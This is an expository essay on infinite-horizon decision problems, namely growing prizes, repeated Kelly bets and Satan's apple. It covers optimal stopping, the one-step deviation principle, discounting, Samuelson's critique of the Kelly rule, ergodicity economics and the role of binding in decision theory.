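The problem refutes the idea that maximising at each step must produce a good strategy. It does not refute the claim that every Bayes strategy is undominated, because it has no Bayes strategy. Only one prior is possible, and no strategy has the highest expected utility under it. The converse claim also survives, since there are no undominated strategies either. Duanmu and Roy's problem, in which an agent must pick a loss greater than 0, also has no Bayes strategies and no undominated ones. In the present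 problem, though, each step has a best action as measured by the value equation, and an agent can take that action every time.

### When an optimal strategy exists

Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, studies problems in which the expected total of all rewards, ignoring their signs, is finite. He proves that such a problem has an optimal strategy exactly when thrifty strategies, which he calls "conserving", can come arbitrarily close to the best attainable value. The prize problem does not meet this condition, because its only thrifty strategy yields 0.

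An optimal strategy does exist, by another of Hordijk's theorems, if there are finitely many positions the agent can be in and finitely many actions in each. The prize problem has infinitely many positions, one for each step. But Hordijk also gives an example with only three positions and infinitely many actions. At each step the agent chooses a probability a of ending the game with a reward of 1 and a probability b of ending it with a reward of 2. Otherwise the game continues. The choice must satisfy b ≤ √a, so a chance at the larger reward always brings some chance of the smaller one. Repeating the same choice at every step has an expected payoff of

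(a + 2b)/(a + b).

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 the payoff is about 1.91, and with a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01 it is about 1.99. It approaches 2 as both probabilities shrink, but if both are 0 the game never ends and pays nothing. Because of this sudden drop, there is no guarantee of an optimal choice even though the set of available choices is compact and the rewards do not depend on the choice. Hordijk shows that with finitely many positions, compact choices and suitably continuous rewards, an optimal strategy exists if every action has a non-zero immediate reward, which rules out waiting with no immediate gain or loss.

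When no strategy is optimal, some may still come close. A stationary strategy bases each action only on the agent's current position. Blackwell proved that if rewards are never negative and the best attainable value from a starting position is finite, a stationary strategy can come within any chosen margin of that value (stated in Sudderth, *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*). In the prize problem, stopping whenever the prize is at least 0.99 comes within 0.01 of the best attainable value from every starting step.

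If the prizes have no upper limit, the strategy may have to depend on the starting position. Peerzada describes an example of Blackwell's in which the prize at step n is 2ⁿ − 1 and each wait carries a 1/2 chance of losing everything. Starting from step n, waiting k more steps and then collecting has an expected value of 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ, which approaches 2ⁿ as k grows but never reaches it. A stationary strategy that collects at some step n gets 1 less than this limit when it starts there, and one that never collects gets 0. So no stationary strategy comes within 0.5 of the limit from every starting step.

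*On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) reports that Blackwell showed that if rewards are never negative, there are countably many positions, and an optimal strategy exists, then some stationary strategy is also optimal. An agent following a stationary strategy chooses based only on its current position, so it doesn't need to remember how it got there.

### Changing one action at a time

The value equation assumes that the agent will do as well as possible after the next step. Another test of a strategy assumes that the agent will return to it after that step. According to the one-step deviation principle, a strategy is optimal from every point if the agent cannot improve the payoff from any point by changing only the action taken there. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the principle to a 1965 paper by Blackwell.

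Waiting for ever fails this test because stopping at step 1 would yield 0.5 instead of 0. Every other strategy fails too. For example, if an agent plans to stop at step 99 or at any later step it finds itself at, then at step 99 it could get about 0.9901 instead of 0.99 by waiting once more and then stopping. The payoffs of any strategy that passed the test would satisfy the value equation and so would all be at least 1, but no strategy yields that much.

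For problems with non-negative rewards, Blackwell proved that a strategy is optimal if no single change improves it. Ross gives a short proof. Following any rival for n steps and then returning to such a strategy is no improvement either. Since rewards after the return can't be negative, the rival's first n rewards add up to no more than the strategy's payoff. This is true for every n, so the rival's whole payoff can't be higher.

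When rewards are never positive, so that the agent is minimising costs, the two tests swap roles. We can describe an example from Ross as an unpaid bill. Each day the agent either pays 1, which settles the bill, or waits at no cost, and nobody ever enforces payment. The strategy of always paying passes the one-step test, because waiting a day and then paying still costs 1. But it isn't optimal, since never paying costs 0. An agent that follows the value equation always waits, because the lowest attainable cost is 0 every day, and waiting for ever is optimal here.

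Strauch proved that with non-negative costs, any strategy that follows the value equation is optimal. If the agent has finitely many actions at each step, one of them always attains the minimum, so an optimal strategy exists. The agent with the bill loses nothing by postponing for ever because it is avoiding a cost, but the agent in the prize problem never receives the reward if it does the same.

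### Continuity at infinity

The one-step test is reliable in any problem with a fixed last step. Suppose a rival strategy does better than the original by changing several actions. The two strategies are the same after the last change, so that change can be tested by itself. If it isn't an improvement, undoing it doesn't make the rival worse, and we can then test the change before it. Since the rival does better overall, at least one of the changes must be an improvement by itself. This argument fails if there are infinitely many changes, because there may be no last one. In the bill problem, never paying and always paying differ every day, so there is no last change to test.

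The usual extra condition is continuity at infinity. It requires that if two courses of play agree for the first k steps, the largest possible difference between their payoffs shrinks to zero as k grows. The changes a rival plan makes after some late step are then worth less than its total improvement, so we can drop them and use the argument for finitely many changes. Yildiz states the principle for such games in *Single deviation-principle*.

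Neither the prize problem nor the bill problem is continuous at infinity. In the prize problem, two agents may both wait for a million steps, after which one stops and collects almost 1 while the other waits forever and gets 0. In the bill problem, an agent that has waited a million days may still pay either 1 or nothing.

No strategy in the prize problem passes the one-step test, so it is vacuously true that every strategy that passes is optimal. Continuity at infinity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the test to guarantee optimality. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) makes a similar point, comparing continuity at infinity with a weaker condition that limits jumps in only one direction. The two problems suggest why limiting one direction can be enough. The one-step test is misleading if infinitely many changes can achieve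 a gain that no finite number can approach, as in the bill problem. In the prize problem, the payoff jumps down in the limit, so making infinitely many changes brings no such gain.

### How discounting repairs the problem

Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Stopping at step t is now worth 0.9ᵗ × (1 − 1/(t + 1)).

| Stop at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
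| Discounted payoff | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.492 | 0 |

Stopping at step 3 is best. The value equation becomes

V(t) = max{1 − 1/(t + 1), 0.9 × V(t + 1)},

where V(t) is the value as judged at step t. At step 2, stopping is worth 0.667 and waiting 0.675, so the agent waits. At step 3, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting 0.72, so it stops. Stepwise maximising now finds the optimal strategy.

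Discounting also makes the problem continuous at infinity. Two courses of play that agree for the first 10 steps can differ in value by at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and two that agree for the first 50 can differ by at most about 0.005. The one-step test therefore works too, and the strategy of stopping at step 3 or any later step passes it. In the bill problem, always paying now correctly fails the test, because waiting a day reduces the cost from 1 to 0.9.

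If rewards are bounded, discounting makes every strategy equalizing in Dubins and Savage's sense, because value that the agent never collects shrinks to nothing. By their theorem, any thrifty strategy is then optimal. Discounting also removes the false solutions of the value equation, since 5 is not equal to 0.9 × 5. As Sudderth explains in his slides, applying the equation's right-hand side to any two bounded candidates multiplies the gap between them by at most the discount factor, so only one bounded solution exists. Small mistakes also stay small, since with a factor of 0.9, an agent whose action at each step is within 0.001 of the best attainable value ends up within 0.01 of it overall.

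With a general discount factor β, waiting is worthwhile while (t + 1)² is less than 1/(1 − β). Agents that discount less wait longer and do better, but this pattern breaks down when there is no discounting at all.

| Discount factor | Best step at which to stop | Discounted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 9 or 10 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 99 or 100 | 0.980 |
| 1 (no discounting) | none | 0 if the agent follows the value equation |

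*Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) observes that the standard proofs of the one-step principle for infinite games assume something that amounts to discounting beyond some finite horizon. This is a substantial assumption about the agent's preferences. A solution for an agent that cares when it gets the prize doesn't show what an agent indifferent to timing should do.

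Discounting can also fail if rewards grow fast enough. If every prize in this problem were multiplied by (10/9)ᵗ, a discount factor of 0.9 would cancel the multiplier and bring back the original problem. Economists therefore also check an end condition. According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, if the best possible value is finite and some plan attains it, the discounted value remaining along that plan must tend to zero.

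### EverBetter wine, the devil's offer and "Trumped"

Philosophers have discussed several problems of this kind. In John Pollock's "EverBetter wine" (1983), an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving and must decide when to drink it. In Edward Gracely's "devil's offer" (1988), someone in hell may play a game once for a place in heaven. The chance of winning is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, the expected payoffs are those of the growing prize. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares describe a related problem of endless postponement, the "procrastination paradox".

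In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) adapt "Trumped" from a puzzle by Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997). Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, where God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Afterwards he will return to Purgatory for ever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. The same thing happens every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell.

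If a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Hell −1, accepting n deals and then refusing is worth n. Each extra deal adds 1, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. Unlike the growing prize, these payoffs have no upper limit, but discounting still helps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, one deal is worth 0.71, two are worth 0.89 and three 0.71, so Donald should accept two.

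Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Donald makes a mistake each time he accepts, because he treats the offer as if it were the last. If he is going to accept all the later offers, accepting this one means staying in Hell for ever, and refusing it is far better. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will make another offer if he refuses.

They prefer this reply to two others. One is to exclude such problems from decision theory, for example by requiring utilities to be bounded, and they would accept this reply only as a last resort. The other is to say that each of Donald's choices is rational but the whole sequence is not. They object that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences would give nobody a reason to choose differently on any day.

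The reply also explains why waiting for ever is a mistake in the prize problem. An agent that expects to keep waiting should see that waiting is worth 0 and stop. But the reply doesn't settle when the agent should stop. If it expects to stop at the next step, it should wait now, and since no strategy passes the one-step test, no plan is the best response to itself at every step. Arntzenius and colleagues themselves find the reply unsatisfying, because they have a harder puzzle in which the agent does take later choices into account. In that puzzle, it matters whether the agent can bind itself to a plan.

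Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate problems with no best option by imagining someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life approaches an upper limit, they suggest picking a very large number, which is vague advice but gets close to the limit. In the prize problem, an agent satisfied with 99% of the limit can stop at step 99. If the value of life grows in proportion to its length, no number comes close to being best, and they think one can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two. The same is true of Donald's deals if he doesn't discount.

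## Staking everything on a favourable bet, round after round

An agent that waits for ever for a growing prize gets nothing because it never collects. A repeated bet can also leave an agent with nothing, by making it go broke. Suppose an agent starts with $1 and can stake any part of its money in each of a series of independent rounds. It gets back double the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses the stake. The agent's utility is linear in money, so the thousandth dollar matters to it as much as the first.

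If the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth, the round multiplies its expected wealth by

0.6 × (1 + f) + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f.

Expected wealth after each round is largest when the agent stakes everything (f = 1), whatever its current wealth, so doing this every time maximises expected wealth over any fixed number of rounds. After ten rounds the mean is 1.2¹⁰, or about $6.19. The agent has $1,024 if it wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of about 0.6%, and nothing in the other 99.4% of cases.

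Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, noted that a gambler in this position would maximise expected capital by staking everything, but "would be broke with probability one" if they continued indefinitely. An agent that never bets almost surely ends up better off, because it keeps its dollar.

### The limit of the expectations

Let Wₙ be the agent's wealth after n rounds of staking everything. Its expected value is 1.2ⁿ, which grows without limit. But a loss comes sooner or later with probability one, and wealth stays at 0 from then on. The limit of Wₙ is therefore 0 almost surely, and so

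limit of E[Wₙ] = ∞, while E[limit of Wₙ] = 0.

Expected wealth can keep growing even as ruin becomes almost certain, because it comes from an ever larger sum with an ever smaller probability. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about $83 million, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 1.5 × 10²².

The dominated convergence theorem allows us to exchange a limit and an expectation if some random quantity with a finite mean is at least as large as Wₙ in every round. The smallest candidate is the highest wealth the agent ever reaches. This equals 2ⁿ with probability 0.6ⁿ × 0.4, so each n contributes 0.4 × 1.2ⁿ to its mean. The sum is infinite, so the theorem does not apply. Because wealth is never negative, the expectation of the limit still cannot exceed the limit of the expectations, which means that extrapolating from finite games can overestimate the value of the endless game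 but not underestimate it.

An upper limit on utility would remove the problem. The expected utility of staking everything for n rounds would approach the utility of having nothing, so the agent would stop preferring this strategy once n was large enough. Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per round would not be enough, because each further round still multiplies expected discounted wealth by 1.08.

### No best strategy for the endless game

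If we judge whole strategies by their wealth in the limit, staking everything for ever has an expected utility of 0 and never betting has an expected utility of 1. So expected utility theory does not recommend staking everything in the endless game. We get that recommendation only if we maximise one step at a time, or solve each finite game and assume that the answer carries over.

The theory doesn't single out any other strategy either. Staking everything for k rounds and then stopping has an expected value of 1.2ᵏ, so stopping after k + 1 rounds always has a higher expected value than stopping after k. For any strategy with a finite expected payoff, some k gives a higher one. Other strategies make wealth grow without limit almost surely, but under linear utility their expected values are all infinite, so the theory doesn't rank them.

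An agent that plans to stop after ten rounds, but cannot bind itself to that plan, has reason to continue if it wins all ten. One more round would raise its expected wealth from $1,024 to about $1,229, and the same argument applies after every later win.

### Almost surely, but not in every state

A state in this game is an infinite sequence of wins and losses. An agent that always stakes everything ends up with nothing in every sequence that contains a loss. In the one remaining sequence, where every round is a win, it keeps getting richer, while an agent that never bets still has $1. That sequence has probability zero but is a possible state, so never betting is better almost surely but does not dominate staking everything.

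Whether this exception saves the strategy from being dominated depends on how we value an endless run of wins. Suppose another agent starts by putting aside 50 cents, half its money, and stakes all the rest in every round. After any loss it still has the 50 cents. On the endless run of wins, both agents' wealth grows without limit. If infinite wealth counts as a single outcome, putting half aside dominates staking everything. If we compare the two agents round by round, the one that stakes everything has almost twice as much after a long run of wins. No other strategy yields as much on that run, so by this standard staking everything is undominated.

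The answer also depends on what counts as a state. If we average over the rounds, as we averaged over the measurement errors in the estimation problems, there is only one state, in which the chance of winning is 0.6. In that state, never betting is worth 1 and staking everything is worth 0, so never betting dominates.

### The Kelly rule

Kelly proposed that the gambler stake a fixed fraction of current wealth, chosen to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. After many rounds, about 60% of them are wins. Wealth therefore grows at an average logarithmic rate of

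G(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per round. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The agent stakes 20% of its money each time, and G is about 0.020, or 2% growth per round. For any bet at these odds, the best fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

| Rounds | Stake everything: mean | Stake everything: chance of not being broke | Stake 20%: mean | Stake 20%: median |
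|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.20 | 60% | $1.04 | $1.20 |
| 10 | $6.19 | 0.6% | $1.48 | $1.22 |
| 50 | $9,100 | 1 in 124 billion | $7.11 | $2.74 |
| 100 | $83 million | 1 in 1.5 × 10²² | $50.50 | $7.49 |

The problem can persist even when the agent stakes less than everything. G falls to zero when f is about 0.39, and above that fraction wealth tends to zero almost surely. An agent that always stakes half its money never goes completely broke, and its expected wealth grows by 10% per round, but its median wealth after 100 rounds is about 3 cents.

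Learning agents can run into the same problem. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a bet that either adds 50% to the stake or takes away 40%, with equal probability. The expected gain is 5% per round, but one win and one loss multiply a fully staked dollar by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, lost money, though less than agents that always staked everything.

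### Breiman's long-run result

Kelly claimed that his gambler would almost surely get and stay ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction. He left open how his rule compared with strategies that vary the stake. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) answered this question with three theorems.

The first concerns the time needed to reach a target. Under a technical condition that the present bet meets, the Kelly rule's expected time to reach a given fortune exceeds any other strategy's by at most a constant, which is the same for every strategy and target. For very large targets, the Kelly rule is at least as fast on average as any other strategy.

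The second theorem concerns the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's after each round. Whatever the rival does, this ratio almost surely approaches a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. The rival therefore has at most a 10% chance of ending up ten or more times richer than the Kelly bettor in the long run.

The third theorem compares the Kelly bettor with a rival whose strategy can never bankrupt them. In each round, the expected logarithmic growth from the rival's stake falls short of the Kelly rule's by some amount, possibly zero. Almost surely, the Kelly bettor becomes infinitely many times richer than the rival exactly when these shortfalls add up to infinity. A rival who always stakes 10% meets this condition, because the shortfall is about 0.005 in every round.

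A rival that departs from the Kelly rule only briefly does not meet the condition in Breiman's theorems. Suppose the rival stakes half its money in the first round and 20% after that. With probability 0.6 it wins the first round and stays 25% richer than the Kelly bettor, and with probability 0.4 it loses and stays 37.5% poorer. The expected ratio of its wealth to the Kelly bettor's is exactly 1. So Breiman's theorems do not imply that the Kelly bettor almost surely overtakes everyone else, let alone that Kelly betting dominates.

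### Samuelson's reply

The Kelly rule picks the same stakes as an agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Daniel Bernoulli introduced logarithmic utility in about 1730, according to Thorp's *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1975). But Kelly denied that his argument had anything to do with how the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because it turns repeated multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies.

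The economist Paul Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that the rule makes it "virtually certain" that one will end up richer in a long sequence, but denied that this makes the rule optimal for everyone. He showed that for an agent whose utility is a power of wealth, the rule is suboptimal for any finite number of rounds and does not even become a good approximation as the number grows.

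The table below shows this for the present bet. Each of these agents stakes the same fraction in every round, however many rounds there are.

| Utility of wealth w | Best stake | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Win rate for which this is the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | $83 million | $0 | 100% |
| √w | 38.5% | $1,650 | $1.11 | 69% |
| ln w | 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 | 60% |
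| −1/w | 10.1% | $7.39 | $4.55 | 55% |

After 100 rounds, a Kelly bettor has about an 82% chance of being ahead of the agent with square-root utility, and this chance approaches 100% as the rounds continue. Yet the agent's expected utility is 7.1 with its own stakes and only 4.4 with the Kelly stakes. In the few cases where the agent comes out ahead, its lead is often large enough to outweigh all the other cases, and the gap in expected utility widens with every round.

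In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson had already objected to judging bets by the chance of ending up ahead. Suppose bet X gains $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses $10, while bet Z loses $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise gains $10. X will probably leave you better off than not betting, and not betting will probably leave you better off than Z. But if the two bets are independent, Z does better than X unless X gains $1 and Z loses $1, which has a probability of only 0.26. The rule "choose whatever will probably leave you better off" therefore ranks the three options in a circle. Kelly's long-run comparison avoids this among fixed stakes, since it ranks them by their growth rates, but it doesn't avoid the objection from utility.

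Supporters of the Kelly rule have largely conceded Samuelson's mathematics. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% on the stake. In 1,000 runs starting from $1,000, the Kelly bettor finished with more than $100,000 in 166 runs, but with only $18 in the worst run. Ziemba also quotes Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that the Kelly portfolio "does better" in the long run, but added that this need not be a reason for an investor with a finite life to choose it. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) likewise describes the dispute as being about whether every investor should follow the rule, not whether Kelly's result is consistent.

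Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain the other agents' choices by studying investors with utilities like those in the table who choose a policy once for a long horizon. Such an investor acts like a Kelly bettor who expects an unusual frequency of good and bad rounds. The last column of the table gives these frequencies for this bet. The agent with square-root utility stakes as if it will win 69% of the time, although its chance of winning that often over 1,000 rounds is about one in a billion. The more cautious agent with utility −1/w stakes as if it will win 55% of the time. Both frequencies become less likely as the horizon grows, but they still determine the optimal stakes.

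Eden and colleagues don't say whether an agent should let such rare events guide its choices. Their result does show that ruin is not evidence of a mistake in the theory. An agent with linear utility that stakes everything for 100 rounds will almost certainly lose its dollar, but it has chosen correctly by its own standard. Staking everything is worse than not betting by that standard only if the game never ends.

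### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues have revived the case for maximising growth under the name "ergodicity economics". *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) proposes that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. Averaging over possible outcomes gives the same answer only for quantities called ergodic. Wealth in the repeated bet is not ergodic, because its expected value grows by 20% per round while almost every agent that stakes everything goes broke. For such bets, the proposal gives the Kelly rule. Peters's *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* describes its main equation as mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility.

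Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity, because it ranks probability distributions and can apply to a choice made only once. They also give an example in which the growth rate is a poor guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 in each round, but otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. The first process has the higher average growth rate, yet almost anyone would choose the second, which yields $10 million with a probability above 0.999. The first would almost surely leave more wealth over an endless series of rounds, so the example counts against using growth rates for short horizons.

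In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) regard the programme as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. In a published reply, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) call this criticism a misunderstanding and point to experiments in which the two theories make different predictions.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments. Participants made risky choices under different rules for how their wealth changed, and the experimenters updated that wealth after every trial. They found strong evidence that people took different risks under different rules, in a way consistent with maximising long-run growth. This counts against describing people by a single fixed utility function, but it doesn't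 answer Samuelson, whose objection was about what someone with a given utility function ought to choose.

Kelly noted that the right stake depends on how wealth accumulates. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so his gains add up instead of multiplying. Kelly advised this gambler to put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every week. With probability one, he would get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently.

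## Infinitely many choices about one apple

The gambler in the last section went broke because chance decided each round and the stakes grew without limit. In Satan's apple, the harder puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues present alongside "Trumped", an agent comes to ruin without chance or unlimited stakes.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take any of them. She gets to eat whatever she takes, but she has to leave the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many slices. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

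*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives Eve a utility of 1/2ⁿ for slice n, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion is worth −10.

| Slices Eve takes | Apple | Expulsion | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slice 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| All of them | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| All except slice 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |

Adding slice n raises Eve's utility by 1/2ⁿ whatever other slices she takes, because one slice can't turn a finite collection into an infinite one. Taking any given slice is therefore better than refusing it, but taking all of them gives her 9 units less utility than taking none. Every utility lies between −10 and 1, and Eve knows all the relevant facts.

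Slice-by-slice dominance compares two actions while holding Eve's other choices fixed, as if they were states of the world. It differs from dominance between strategies, because a strategy here is a whole set of slices and, as in the prize problem, there is only one state. Every strategy is dominated, since any finite set is worse than a larger finite set and any infinite set is worse than taking nothing. Randomising doesn't help, because every mixture is worth less than 1 and finite sets come as close to 1 as one likes.

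As with the growing prize, no strategy is Bayes and none is undominated, and both statements linking the two properties still hold. The apple problem is a counterexample to a different idea, that an agent who never takes a dominated action at any single choice will end up with a good plan.

### Choosing the whole set at once

Suppose Eve must choose her whole set of slices in a single decision. Satan argues that slice 1 belongs in the set, because she does better with it whatever else she takes. The same argument applies to every other slice.

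Arntzenius and colleagues explain why this sounds convincing with the example of choosing an outfit. Suppose your green trousers go better than any other pair with every combination of your other clothes. If you have finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise changing trousers would improve it. The same reasoning about Eve shows only that a best set of slices, if one existed, would contain every slice. No best set exists, so nothing follows about whether she should take slice 1. Their first thesis is that in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to choose the dominant option in each part of a decision.

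As with the choice of a lifespan, the advice for Eve is to take a large finite number of slices. With Meacham's utilities, even ten would be enough, since no other set of slices could add more than 0.001 to her utility. Meacham handles such cases by permitting any act whose expected utility is within some tiny margin of the upper limit.

*God Meets Satan's Apple* (Rubio 2017) discusses a similar problem, faced by a creator who can always make a better world. One of Rubio's rules for such problems is that if an option is impermissible, so is any option it dominates. So if any of Eve's sets are permissible, the permissible ones are all those above some level of utility. The rule doesn't fix that level, but under it Eve can't rule out ten slices while allowing herself five.

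### Choosing one slice at a time

In the other version, Satan offers the slices in order. In Meacham's telling, the first offer comes after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so all the offers are over within two minutes. Arntzenius and colleagues say that what Eve should do in this version depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan and how she expects each choice to influence later ones.

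If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking only the first million slices. She is then in the same position as if she were choosing the whole set at once.

If she can't bind herself, her present choice may still influence later ones. Suppose she is confident that taking slice 1 would lead her to take every other slice, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. She should then refuse slice 1, since 0 is better than −9.

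A better plan is to take the first ten slices and refuse the rest, but to take every later slice if she ever takes one beyond the tenth. If she expects to follow this plan, she has no reason to take slice 11, because doing so would lead to expulsion. After a lapse, she has no reason to refuse just one slice, because she would still go on to take infinitely many. The plan therefore passes the one-step test at every point. So does the plan of taking every slice regardless of what she did before, since skipping one slice would only lose her that slice. The test therefore can't be used to choose between the first plan, which is worth 0.999, and the second, which is worth −9.

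Suppose Eve is certain that her present choice won't affect later ones. She then does better to take each slice than to refuse it, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take them all. Planning to stop after a million slices doesn't help if she is free to revise the plan, because slice 1,000,001 would still add utility. Donald's mistake in "Trumped" was to ignore his later choices, but Eve can predict hers perfectly. If she is going to take all the other slices anyway, refusing slice 1 lowers her utility from −9 to −9.5.

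Their second thesis is that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are liable to suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". In the familiar case, Ulysses wants to bind himself because he expects the sirens to distort his values. Eve needs the ability to bind herself even though her values never change.

The binding must also be extremely reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every slice, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one anyway. Over infinitely many slices, she almost surely takes infinitely many. She is safe only if the chances of a lapse shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, for example by halving each time.

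To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, each of whom decides about one slice. The advisers sit in separate cubicles, decide simultaneously and care only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows he can't affect the others, so he should advise taking slice 37, and the same holds for every other adviser. Each adviser acts sensibly, but Eve is expelled because together they advise her to take every slice.

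Adviser 37 might think that the others reason as he does, so that his refusing would be evidence that they refuse too. Under evidential decision theory, this is a reason to refuse, because an act's value depends on what one should expect on learning that one has performed it. Under causal decision theory, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept, only the act's effects matter. Meacham removes this reason to refuse by stipulating that Eve regards her choices as causally and evidentially independent, so both theories lead her to take every slice.

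### Fred and the roubles

Arntzenius and colleagues also consider Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He can't bind himself to a plan, and he is certain that no answer influences a later one. He is indifferent on each occasion because no single answer decides whether he wins. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

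One reply is that the story leaves out a relevant fact. Fred may be able to form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, which would make winning more likely. If he can form this intention, failing to do so is irrational. If he can't, or if he forms it and is unlucky enough to say "0" every time anyway, none of his decisions is irrational. An ordinary intention may be enough for Fred because he never has a reason to abandon it, whereas Eve has a reason to abandon her plan at every slice after the one where she meant to stop.

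Fred's case is in one respect a stronger argument against stepwise maximising than Eve's. His problem has best strategies, namely all those with infinitely many 1s, and they dominate always saying "0". Yet on each occasion, saying "0" ties with saying "1" for the highest expected utility. Stepwise maximising can therefore produce a dominated strategy even when Bayes strategies exist.

A similar puzzle, "Rouble trouble", comes from a 1999 paper by Arntzenius and Barrett. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for an endless series of offers, at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on towards 1:00. Each time, he may take ten numbered roubles on condition that he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. He always accepts, so after n offers he has 9n roubles. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and rouble n at the nth.

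If Donald accepts only finitely many of the later offers, accepting this one leaves him nine roubles richer. If he accepts infinitely many, he ends up with nothing whether or not he accepts this one. Accepting is therefore never worse and sometimes better, but accepting every time loses him the million dollars. With the apple, taking a slice is better in both cases, and the winnings need not grow without limit.

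### What else the appeal to binding would excuse

Meacham states the assumption behind the second thesis as the "Binding Principle": if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. Meacham then asks what other results we would have to discount if we accepted this principle.

In the Newcomb problem, followers of evidential decision theory take one box and usually get a million dollars, while followers of causal decision theory take both and usually get a thousand. Evidential theorists therefore ask why causal theorists aren't rich if they are so smart. Causal theorists reply with cases where the evidential theory does badly. In Gibbard and Harper's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and followers of either theory take both whatever they see. The predictor foresees this, so the box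 that could have held the million is usually empty.

In another case, due to Arntzenius, an agent bets on each of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether that bet will win or lose. Whichever message the agent hears, the evidential theory favours the Red Sox, since a winning bet on them pays a dollar more and a losing bet costs a dollar less. An agent who follows this theory can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while one who follows the causal theory ignores the message, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

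A follower of the evidential theory who could bind herself would do well in both cases, by committing to one box before seeing the contents and to the Yankees before hearing the predictions, so under the Binding Principle neither case counts against the theory. Newcomb's problem still counts against the causal theory, because the predictor may have acted before the agent was born, when no commitment could influence the prediction. Causal theorists who use the principle to defend their theory against Satan's apple therefore lose two replies to their main rival, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists.

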